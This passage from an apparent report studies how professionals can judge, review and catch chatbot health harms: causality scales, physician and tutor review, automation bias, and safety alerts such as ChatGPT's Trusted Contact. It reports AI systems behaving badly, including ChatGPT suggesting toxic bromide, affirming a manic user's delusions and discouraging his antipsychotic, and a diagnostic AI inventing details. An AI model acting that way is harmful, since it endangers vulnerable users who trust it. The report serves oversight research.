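The raters had only short written accounts, which often left out how firmly the person held a belief. A clinician can ask the patient about this, so agreement might be better in practice. The raters in the Vanderbilt study, who had medical notes, agreed 86.1% of the time when they sorted patients into the three groups. But Bergson and colleagues give no kappa, so it is unclear how much better that is.

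### Causality assessment in the bromide case

Drug-safety specialists have dealt with this kind of disagreement for decades. Two of their methods, both designed for medicines, are widely used. The first is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish body that analyses reports of side effects from around the world. An assessor considers the whole case and classes it as certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional (more information is needed) or unassessable.

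The definitions depend heavily on what happens when the patient stops the medicine. *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013), from New Zealand's medicines regulator, Medsafe, classes a reaction as "certain" if the timing is plausible, nothing else explains it, and it improves when the medicine is stopped. It must also return when the patient takes the medicine again, where such a "rechallenge" is appropriate. A reaction is "probable" if the timing is suitable, it improves when the medicine is stopped, and no other cause is likely, but a rechallenge isn't required. A case is usually "possible" when the timing fits but something else could also explain the event.

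The second method, the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. A total of 9 or more means a definite reaction, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. In the original test, two physicians and four pharmacists assessed the same 63 cases. When they relied on clinical judgement, their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. With the scale, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, according to Medical Algorithms' *Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. Structured questions can evidently help professionals agree, so it is worth seeing how these questions work when the suspected cause is a chatbot.

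The bromide case contains two causal claims: that bromide made the man ill, and that ChatGPT's advice led to the illness. An assessor might score them as follows.

| Naranjo question (shortened) | Suspect: bromide | Suspect: ChatGPT's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports? | Yes: +1 | No: 0 |
| 2. Did the harm come after the exposure? | Yes: +2 | Yes, by his account: +2 |
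| 3. Did it improve on withdrawal? | Yes: +1 | Cannot tell: 0 |
| 4. Did it return on re-exposure? | Not tried: 0 | Not tried: 0 |
| 5. Could something else have caused it? | Unlikely: +2 | Cannot tell: 0 |
| 6. Did it return with a placebo? | Not tried: 0 | No equivalent: 0 |
| 7. Was there a toxic level in the blood? | Yes: +1 | No equivalent: 0 |
| 8. Did the severity change with the dose? | Not known: 0 | No equivalent: 0 |
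| 9. Had a similar exposure caused it before? | Not known: 0 | Not known: 0 |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the harm? | Yes: +1 | Yes: +1 |
| Total | 8 (probable) | 3 (possible) |

The answers to question 5 are debatable. The man's restrictive diet had left him short of several vitamins, including B12, and a lack of B12 can cause psychiatric symptoms. A strict assessor might therefore give bromide −1 instead of +2, lowering its total to 5, which still rates as "probable". The man had also studied nutrition and wanted to eliminate chloride, so he might have found bromide on a website without the chatbot. Counting that as an alternative cause would lower the chatbot's total to 2, which still rates as "possible".

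Question 3 fits the chatbot badly, because once someone has acted on a piece of advice, taking away its source doesn't undo the harm. The man recovered because he stopped eating bromide and had treatment. He would have stayed ill if he had given up ChatGPT but kept eating bromide, and he would probably have recovered even if he had kept using ChatGPT.

Question 4 is no better. Giving him the advice again to see whether he poisoned himself would be unethical, and it would tell us little because he now knows what bromide does. A second tablet from the same packet is practically identical to the first, but a chatbot's answer can vary each time, and the company may have replaced the model since.

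The scale also has no place for one of the most useful pieces of evidence in the case: the doctors put a similar question to ChatGPT, and its answer again included bromide. This shows that the product could give such an answer, without a specific warning, to someone who wasn't already ill or looking for bromide, though it doesn't show what the man read. Professionals can run this sort of check in a few minutes, provided they do it before the model changes and write down which version they used.

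### Harder cases, and questions that would fit them

Delusions fit the Naranjo scale even less well than poisoning does. Question 2 needs a starting point, but these harms tend to build up over days or weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes. Question 10 asks for objective evidence, and no blood test can confirm a delusion. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026) used AI agents to gather evidence for Naranjo scores. Their rules classed every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, which scores zero on Question 10.

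Suppose someone has a first episode of psychosis after using a chatbot and never uses it again. The timing fits, there is no other plausible cause, and the symptoms grew with heavier use and faded when the use stopped. Without conclusive earlier reports or objective evidence, even this nearly ideal case scores 6, which means "probable", and real cases are much less clear.

Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Unlike the doctors in the bromide case, they had a transcript of the patient's conversation with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." It played down the possibility of mania even after he had gone to hospital. Yet Shah and Morrin call its contribution to his illness speculative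 and consider the drugs the more likely cause.

Taking the chatbot away couldn't show whether it had contributed to these patients' symptoms. The hospital restricted one patient's chatbot use while also giving him medication, helping him sleep and keeping him away from drugs, so any of these could explain his improvement. The 19-year-old with the chatbot called Noah reduced his use after switching to long-acting injections. The 13-year-old lost her phone and started an antipsychotic. She had also had a probable viral infection, consumed energy drinks and had a family history of mood disorders, and she was eventually diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Doctors can't ethically withhold treatment from someone in that state just to find out whether removing the chatbot would be enough.

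Alternative causes are difficult to judge even for ordinary medicines. Lopez and colleagues found that AI-assisted scores matched those of human experts in 85.4% of cases on question 5, which asks about alternative causes, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. This question matters more for chatbots because withdrawal and re-exposure provide so little evidence.

One way around the problem is to make a narrower claim. Shah and Morrin can't say whether ChatGPT made their patient manic, but the transcript shows that it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic. He had refused the drug in the emergency department and cited the chatbot's advice as an influence. There is much better evidence that ChatGPT contributed to this refusal than to the psychosis. The same goes for Noah and the skipped doses. Claims like these would also be more useful to a developer,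 because replies that discourage prescribed medication are easier to look for than replies that cause mania.

In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) recommend that clinicians take a "technological history" in every psychiatric assessment. They also discuss whether "AI psychosis" should become a recognised diagnosis. A recognised diagnosis could remind doctors to ask about chatbots and make cases easier to count. It could also lead them to blame the chatbot too readily, because the name implies a cause that nobody has established. For example, the 13-year-old was diagnosed with bipolar disorder, but Aquilina's title calls her case AI-associated psychosis.

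A clinician taking a technological history could record the facts first and decide later whether the chatbot contributed to the harm. They would note which product the patient used, whether the belief or plan appeared in the conversation before the patient held it, and whether the chatbot introduced it or only agreed. They would also record what the patient did next and whether the same question still produces the same answer. Most of this requires the transcript, and Bergson and colleagues likewise call for studies that include chat logs.

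Professionals don't need to judge a chatbot's contribution to a harm "probable" before they report it. If they wait for proof, they will probably never report a chatbot. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a safety signal for a medicine typically takes more than one case report, so a single "possible" case can still be worth sending.

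## Correcting an AI answer before the user acts on it

A professional who sees a bad answer before anyone acts on it only has to judge the answer, not work out what caused a harm. In the 2025 study *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, fifteen physicians assessed chatbot answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), they read 888 answers from four public chatbots and classed between 5% and 13% as unsafe, depending on the chatbot, meaning that the answers could harm a patient or caregiver who followed them.

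These chatbots date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But some of the problems the physicians looked for would be easy to miss in any model's answers, because every sentence in the answer could be true. In one example, a parent mentions that a child passed out during a sporting event, and the chatbot doesn't ask any questions that might reveal a heart condition.

There are three ways for a professional to check an AI answer before it causes harm. With prior approval, the user sees the answer only after the professional releases it. With later verification, the user gets the answer at once and the professional checks it afterwards. With a user-initiated check, nobody reviews the answer unless the user takes it to a pharmacist, librarian or clinician.

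### Prior approval

Google tested prior approval with a version of AMIE, its experimental system for diagnosing patients by text chat (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The AI asks about the patient's symptoms and history but is meant to withhold any diagnosis or treatment advice, and a second AI agent screens its replies for both. The system then writes a medical note and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads these beside the full transcript and edits them as they see fit. The physician then either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly, so the patient sees only the physician's version if the two disagree.

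In 60 simulated consultations with actors, physicians accepted the AI's message, with or without edits, 93.3% of the time. Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

Independent physicians who compared the notes before and after editing found that the edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and worsened it in 13. They found no significant improvement in the treatment plans either. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the editors and the raters may have had different purposes in mind, since doctors also write notes for billing and for colleagues. The editors did consistently remove details that the AI had made up, a benefit the diagnosis scores didn't measure.

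Schools have tried prior approval too. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the maths platform Eedi report a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. Seventeen human tutors checked every message an AI tutor drafted, and approved, edited or replaced it before a pupil could see it. They sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Pupils learned at least as much as they did from human tutors working alone.

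The tutors edited most often for pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of the changes. The AI would keep asking a pupil to explain an answer after the pupil had lost patience. Another 19.5% of the edits adjusted the tone. A later review of the edits found no harmful content and only five factual errors, or about one in every 700 drafts. The tutors mostly contributed their knowledge of teenagers. A tutor who was there only to catch errors would have had very little to do, and would have found it hard to stay alert for something so rare.

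Review can also be quick. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye doctors in India to answer common questions about cataract surgery. The doctors took 27.9 seconds on average to review and edit an AI draft, compared with 52.0 seconds to write an answer from scratch. They changed only 23.6% of the drafts. One doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do so after one week because it was "not completely wrong".

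Lightly editing a good AI draft may be safer than relying on a busy doctor's own short reply. Other doctors, who rated the answers without knowing their origin, judged seven of the 144 reviewed drafts harmful, compared with 14 of the 144 answers that doctors had written alone.

### Later verification

Checking an answer after the user has received it means they don't have to wait, but they may act on a wrong answer before the correction arrives. The delay therefore matters a great deal, and it has ranged from zero to several days.

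The shortest delay between an AI answer and its correction was in AMIE's first study with real patients, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). At a Boston clinic, 100 people chatted with the system up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live through screen sharing and could interrupt if the patient seemed distressed or at risk. After the chat, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

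Physicians did not have to stop any of the study's 100 chats. They made remarks to patients three times, once because the AI had described a past operation as upcoming. The true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Each chat also needed one doctor, so the study saved no doctor's time during the chats.

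*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes Mo, a chatbot that the French health insurer Alan added to its medical advice service. A general practitioner had to rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes. A doctor who hid a message had to take over the conversation, and Mo could not rejoin it. Even when nothing went wrong, the doctor read the whole exchange at the end and checked in with the patient.

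Over three weeks in autumn 2024, the doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid another three. They flagged one of the 298 completed conversations for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Patients typically replied to Mo in about a minute, so they could have read several more messages before a doctor had to review the first.

The results are encouraging, but Alan paid for the study. The supervising doctors also supplied the safety ratings, so the figures exclude any errors they overlooked. Mo declined 41% of conversations as out of scope, including those that showed signs of mental distress.

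*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment...* (Sachdeva, Ramjee et al., 2024) followed 318 patients and relatives who used CataractBot on WhatsApp over 24 weeks at an eye hospital in Bangalore. The bot answered within about nine seconds and marked the answer as unverified. It then sent the question and answer to the patient's doctor, or to a coordinator if the question was about scheduling or insurance, and asked whether the answer was accurate and complete. If the expert said yes, the patient got a notice that an expert had verified the answer. If the expert said no, the bot told the patient to wait for a correction, which the expert typed and the bot merged into a new answer. Verification took 160 minutes on average.

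CataractBot also reused the corrections. A senior surgeon chose which ones to add to the collection of hospital information the bot drew on. Experts judged 65.60% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks, and 84.62% in the last four. There was no comparison group, so the experts may simply have become more willing to press "yes". However, leniency can't explain why the bot also answered "I don't know" less often as the collection grew.

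The experts sometimes disagreed. One doctor verified the advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another corrected it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the collection, so the bot variously gave the answer as "10 days", "2 weeks" and "10-14 days". The experts also left 25.14% of the logistical questions unverified, compared with 1.26% of the medical ones. Many of the unverified questions concerned one patient's schedule, so answering them would not have improved the bot or saved the experts work later.

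The longest delays came with ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in rural Rajasthan, many of whom had only a few weeks' initial training. Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) wanted to spare the overworked nurse-midwives who supervise the workers, so the bot forwarded a question only when it could not find an answer. At least three nurse-midwives then had to agree before the bot sent a reply.

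In 107 days the bot forwarded 264 questions, and the nurse-midwives agreed on answers to 19. Those answers took an average of 58.59 hours to reach the health worker, who had usually found one elsewhere by then. The nurse-midwives received no pay for the extra work and worried about the workload and about being held accountable for their answers.

ASHABot's design is also poorly suited to catching errors, because it forwards questions to nurse-midwives only when the bot answers "I don't know". In a pilot with 374 questions, the bot gave that answer 75 times and gave nine inaccurate answers. The nurse-midwives would see the 75 questions but none of the nine mistakes. Doctors and field staff monitored the conversations during the study, but a larger service might not have this monitoring.

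Experts' corrections can therefore be incorporated into a chatbot, at least when someone has the job of selecting them. In both Indian projects, the corrections changed a local collection of documents but not the underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4. The Bangalore doctors' work would therefore not have helped a cataract patient who asked ChatGPT the same question.

### User-initiated checks

Most people who use consumer AI have no one reviewing its answers, so they would have to arrange a check themselves. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, ranked chatbot misuse as the top health technology hazard for 2026 and, according to RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards*, advises users to verify health information with knowledgeable professionals.

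A user-initiated check starts when the user doubts an answer, or checks one that seems fine as a precaution. They show it to the professional or describe it from memory. The professional sees only what the user brings, and may have to ask for the original question to notice that the chatbot missed something. If the professional disagrees with the chatbot, the user decides whom to believe. The developer doesn't find out unless one of them reports it.

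No study seems to have measured how often pharmacists or librarians catch errors in the AI answers people bring them. A pharmacist may know what else the customer takes, which would help them spot some errors, and a librarian can often find out whether a reference exists by searching for it. But we don't know how many bad answers reach them, or how many they would miss.

In the Boston study, the clinician due to see the patient received the AI transcript and a summary before each appointment. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read either. A pharmacist whose customer holds up a phone at the counter would probably have less time than these clinicians, who had agreed to take part in a study and had the text in advance.

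Checks that users initiate also depend on them suspecting a problem. People are likely to bring in answers that sound odd, but the most dangerous answers may sound reasonable. For example, the parent of the child who collapsed has no way of noticing that the chatbot left out a question.

### Automation bias

Even a professional who reads the answer may show automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when their own judgement or a little checking would have shown it to be wrong.

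NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions offered to half of the physicians. That half scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, so the training did not fully protect them from the errors.

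A more detailed experiment, reported in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), shows when doctors are most likely to be misled. In it, 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 exam-style questions alone. For each question, they then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

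In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the grouping depends on the doctors' own ratings, so a doctor who already found CORA persuasive may have rated its sources more favorably. Still, a citation that looks relevant could plausibly keep a reviewer from objecting.

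Chanda and colleagues don't consider this blanket automation bias, because the doctors rejected a good deal of CORA's advice. But the doctors rejected too much of it. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), more than the doctors were with its help. The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 where it was right. If they had been approving CORA's answers for patients, the patients would have received fewer correct answers than from CORA alone.

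That result may not carry over to ordinary practice, because exam questions supply all the relevant facts, whereas a real reviewer may know something about the patient that the AI doesn't. But the result fits the AMIE simulation, in which physicians' edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

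### Requiring review by law

Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act requires a licensed professional to review and approve any therapeutic recommendation or treatment plan that an AI generates, according to Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, an opinion piece by two researchers. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy in the state, and they may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and records. The law appears to ban AI products that claim to provide therapy on their own, and some of these have blocked users in Illinois.

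The law requires prior approval only within professional therapy. According to the Undark piece, most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general-purpose chatbots at home, and it is unclear how the law applies to them.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has argued against relying on rules that require a person to check an algorithm's output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at telling when an algorithm is wrong. As a result, he argued, the policies give agencies a false sense of security in adopting flawed systems, and shift the blame for errors from those who built and bought the systems to the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

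Both points apply to chatbots, although Green was writing about governments. The CORA figures support the first. On the second, an earlier pilot of CataractBot found that patients trusted the bot because doctors verified its answers. A "checked by a doctor" label would probably raise trust in a general-purpose chatbot too, whether or not the checks caught many errors.

Green's argument is strongest when an organisation is deciding whether to adopt a system, but the public has already adopted chatbots. If professionals refused to review chatbots' answers, people would still get those answers, but without review. Review can also improve later answers, as the Bangalore doctors' corrections seem to have done.

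I find this reply convincing for services that measure what their reviewers catch. Green's own remedy is to make agencies show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it, and a hospital could produce such evidence fairly cheaply. It could add known errors to the reviewers' queue, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients, and count how many the reviewers miss. It should also count how many good answers the reviewers make worse. Without such a test, a rule like Illinois's guarantees that a professional approved the advice but not that the approval made it safer.

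### Where there are enough reviewers

Extending prior approval to general-purpose chatbots would take an enormous amount of labour. RISE cites an OpenAI analysis that put the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health at more than 40 million a day. Reviewing one answer for 1% of them, at three minutes each, would take

40,000,000 × 0.01 × 3 minutes = 1,200,000 minutes = 20,000 hours a day.

That is 2,500 people working eight-hour shifts with no breaks, every day of the year. A large company could conceivably pay for this, but 99% of the users would still get no review. Covering everyone would take 250,000 people a day. Even at the eye doctors' pace of 27.9 seconds per answer, the work would take nearly 39,000 people, and those doctors were answering routine questions about a single operation.

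A random 1% would also catch very few of the bad answers. The lowest rate of unsafe answers among the four chatbots in the physicians' test was 5%. At that rate, about 2 million people a day would receive an unsafe answer, and reviewers would see 20,000 of those answers. Reviewers would catch many more if an automated filter, like those behind some services' safety alerts, chose the riskiest answers for them. But even with a perfect filter, they could check only 400,000 of the 2 million.

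If newer models gave unsafe answers only 0.5% of the time, there would be 200,000 such answers a day, and the same reviewers could in principle see them all. They would still need a filter that could recognise an unsafe answer, including one whose only fault is that the chatbot failed to ask a question. A developer with a filter that good might do better to have the chatbot rewrite the answer immediately.

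Review is much more manageable in a small service that covers a limited subject and has professionals who are already responsible for its users. CataractBot received about 12 messages a day, shared among seven experts. Mo sent about 60 messages a day to patients of a service that already employed doctors to answer them. Hospitals, insurers' advice lines, therapy practices and supervised tutoring could all handle this much review. Approving answers before they are sent suits these services when a wrong answer could do serious harm and the user can wait. Checking answers afterwards suits routine questions, if someone has paid time to do it and the correction arrives before the user is likely to act.

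Public libraries and community pharmacies can't control how many people ask them to check an AI answer. If one in a hundred of the people who ask ChatGPT about health each day spent three minutes checking an answer with a pharmacist, pharmacies, rather than OpenAI, would have to supply 20,000 hours of staff time a day. They could probably cope with occasional checks of answers to the riskiest questions.

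## Safety alerts that AI services send to trusted people

A pharmacist or librarian can check only the AI answers that people choose to bring in. Some AI services directly contact someone close to the user when a conversation suggests danger. These alerts are the best-developed link between AI developers and the people around a user, but very little information comes back to the service from the people it contacts.

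### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

The version for adults launched in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a user can nominate one adult, such as a friend, relative or carer. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role, and the feature turns on only if they accept within a week. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.

From then on, automated systems look for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk. When they find it, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they also judge the risk to be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text or in the app.

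The message gives a general reason and a link to advice, but no transcript. The sample message in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the person "discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". On the same help page, OpenAI promises not to send a conversation to the reviewers until the user has received the warning.

Trusted Contact seems a reasonable compromise on privacy. The user chooses the recipient in advance and is told about a possible alert before it is sent, and the recipient learns enough about the user's state to know to call. But the alert doesn't describe the chatbot's behaviour, so the contact would get the same message whether ChatGPT had talked the user out of a suicide plan or encouraged it. The feature may protect users, but it gives the contact almost no way to oversee the AI.

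The feature also depends on people setting it up. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations at the time. OpenAI also does not offer it in business or education workspaces, which excludes students who use a university's ChatGPT account.

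OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT may suggest the feature to a user in distress. That is late, because the person they nominate has up to a week to accept. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said that offering the feature to everyone before any emergency would be ideal.

Some of the people most at risk may never nominate anyone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. But in focus groups run by Ursula Whiteside's suicide prevention nonprofit, members of its peer support groups liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. These people already know they are at risk and have someone to name, so the feature probably suits them better than people who have become isolated.

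### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact grew out of alerts that OpenAI introduced for parents in September 2025. Under OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, the alerts are on by default once a parent and a teenager link their accounts. As with Trusted Contact, trained reviewers assess each case, and the parent doesn't see the conversation. The alerts cover serious self-harm concerns and accounts that OpenAI bans over conversations about violence. In August 2026, the company announced it was adding eating disorders.

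A teenager has less control over these alerts than an adult has over Trusted Contact. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent finds out if the teenager does it.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts for its October 2026 report, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent. According to the report, none of these accounts produced an alert. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

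The headline figure in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) isn't a miss rate, because many of the prompts came from the same few accounts and a parent would not need a separate alert for each prompt.

OpenAI disputes the result. It says the alerts can take hours to become active after a parent and teenager link accounts, and that most of the tests may have finished before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been active long enough, and that none received a timely alert.

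OpenAI's explanation can't apply to those older accounts, though reviewers may have seen some of the scripted chats and found them unconvincing. A fairer test would begin a week after the accounts are linked. If Common Sense Media is right that alerts depend on a long history, that dependence would help avoid false alarms but would miss a teenager who mentions suicide only once.

Parents may get no alerts about a teenager who signs up as an adult. ChatGPT is supposed to estimate a user's age from how they use it. But when Common Sense Media tested accounts registered as adults over many days, none switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

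### What the recipient can tell OpenAI

A parent or friend who follows up on an alert learns whether the person was really in danger, which OpenAI can't see. The person might be in crisis, or might have been writing a short story that set off the alert.

OpenAI documents no way for trusted contacts to report that an alert was mistaken or what happened next. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives careful advice on how to start the conversation, how to ask directly about suicide and when to call the emergency services. The main help page invites general feedback on the feature through a chat bubble. OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact* directs contacts to the company's support staff, but only to give up the role. Parents are slightly better off because their alerts explain how to contact support, though the help page doesn't state whether support staff record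 false alarms.

Without this information, OpenAI can measure how often its reviewers agree with its automated system, but not how often either was right. Each alert could include a link for the recipient to report whether the person was in danger, was not in danger or could not be reached. The reply would be second-hand, but it would connect a known conversation with what happened afterward.

The replies would sometimes be wrong or missing, because a suicidal person may tell a friend that everything is fine, and a friend who has spent the night in an emergency department may not fill in a form. Consent is also a problem, because the user agreed that OpenAI could message the friend, not that the friend could report back on the user's mental health. OpenAI could ask for that permission when the user nominates the contact.

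### Teachers who can read the chat

In schools, a teacher often receives the conversation as well as the alert. SchoolAI's *Student Safety* describes a teaching tool that checks pupils' chats as they happen and flags mentions of self-harm, threats of violence and inappropriate content. The teacher who opened the session gets an email and can read the whole exchange. SchoolAI says its system deliberately flags too much and leaves the decision to the teacher.

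MagicSchool, a rival, tries harder to avoid unnecessary alerts. According to its *Student Moderations*, the system considers whether a pupil is expressing something personal or analysing a text for an assignment, and it separates urgent alerts from those that can wait. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, the alerts teachers receive about its AI tutor look the same however serious the problem is. Only administrators, in districts that have chosen to notify them, get emails that clearly label serious cases. A teacher who has opened several emails about swearing could easily leave the next one until after class, even if it is about something serious.

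Someone also has to be at work to read the alerts. MagicSchool lets teachers leave a chat room open day and night, and its alerts continue outside school hours. SchoolAI lets some schools restrict its general chat assistant to hours when staff can respond.

In *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), England's Department for Education asks suppliers to log prompts and responses, and to alert school staff when a pupil tries to reach harmful content or discloses something that suggests a safeguarding problem. Before the product goes live, the supplier should obtain and confirm contact details for the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection. The product should also detect signs of distress that build up over time, such as spikes in use at night, repeated refusals to end a session and phrases like "no one will help".

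The standards also call for a formal complaints mechanism for schools to escalate safety problems with the software. A teacher could then report a bad alert or a bad answer to the supplier, whereas OpenAI's trusted contacts have no such mechanism. But the standards are guidance for products intended for education, so they do little about the chatbot on a pupil's own phone.

A teacher who has the transcript and sees the pupil every day is unusually well placed to connect what a chatbot wrote with what happened next. The alerts help less with this because they mostly respond to what pupils write. MagicSchool, for example, checks every student message. If a pupil calmly asks about dieting and gets dangerous advice, the question may not set off an alert, and the teacher would find the advice only by reading the chat.

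### How many alerts are correct

Any system that looks for rare events will raise many false alarms, even if it is accurate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These groups overlap somewhat. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that small changes in method could alter them considerably.

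If the rates still hold, 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1.8 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. Neither Trusted Contact nor the parental alerts list psychosis or mania as a reason to notify anyone. Yet in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, a relative or partner often recognised that someone had lost touch with reality.

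An illustrative calculation shows how the false alarms arise. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, that the automated system detects 90% of them, and that it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The share of flags that are correct is

(0.0015 × 0.90) / (0.0015 × 0.90 + 0.9985 × 0.01) ≈ 0.12, or 12%.

Now suppose human reviewers keep 90% of the correct flags and discard 95% of the false ones. That would give the following numbers per million users.

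| Stage | At risk | Not at risk | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 0.15% |
| Flagged by the system | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Alerts after human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% |

The alerts would cover 81% of the users at risk (1,215 of 1,500), and about three in ten alerts would be false. Human review does most to keep that share low, but it also misses another 135 people who were in danger. OpenAI makes a similar point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

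None of these accuracy figures was measured, and those for the reviewers may be too optimistic. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies to sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Judging whether a user is in danger is a different task, but not obviously an easier one.

The 81% figure also holds only if every user has nominated a contact. If only one at-risk user in 20 had done so, alerts would go out for about 4% of those at risk. Persuading more users to nominate a contact could therefore achieve much more than improving the detector.

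More sign-ups would mean more work for the reviewers. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users had a contact, that would be 12 million people, and the system in this example would flag about 136,000 of them a week. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take 6,800 hours, or 170 people working 40-hour weeks. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, which suggests its system flags far fewer people, few users have nominated a contact, or both. With a stricter system, a larger share of the alerts would be correct, but it would probably miss more people.

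OpenAI has not published the share of its alerts that turn out to be correct. The best figures come from older software that scans what pupils write on school accounts and devices, including emails, documents and chats with friends. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of records from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. One student said the program had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

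A chatbot's alerts could be better or worse than this, since Gaggle also looks for nudity and violence. The records also can't show how many pupils in danger the program missed. But in Lawrence, people who knew the pupils decided whether each alert was justified, a check that OpenAI appears to lack. After Gaggle wrongly flagged a photography class's pictures as nudity, district officials say they adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. Professionals' corrections therefore changed the product's behavior in a small way, at least in one district.

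### Whether alerts prevent harm

No study seems to have tested whether alerts from chatbots reduce suicide attempts or other harm. School officials in Lawrence say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those pupils would have come to harm without the alerts, or how many would have got help from a teacher or friend anyway.

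In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. These figures show that staff took the alerts seriously, but they don't measure whether the children were better off. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

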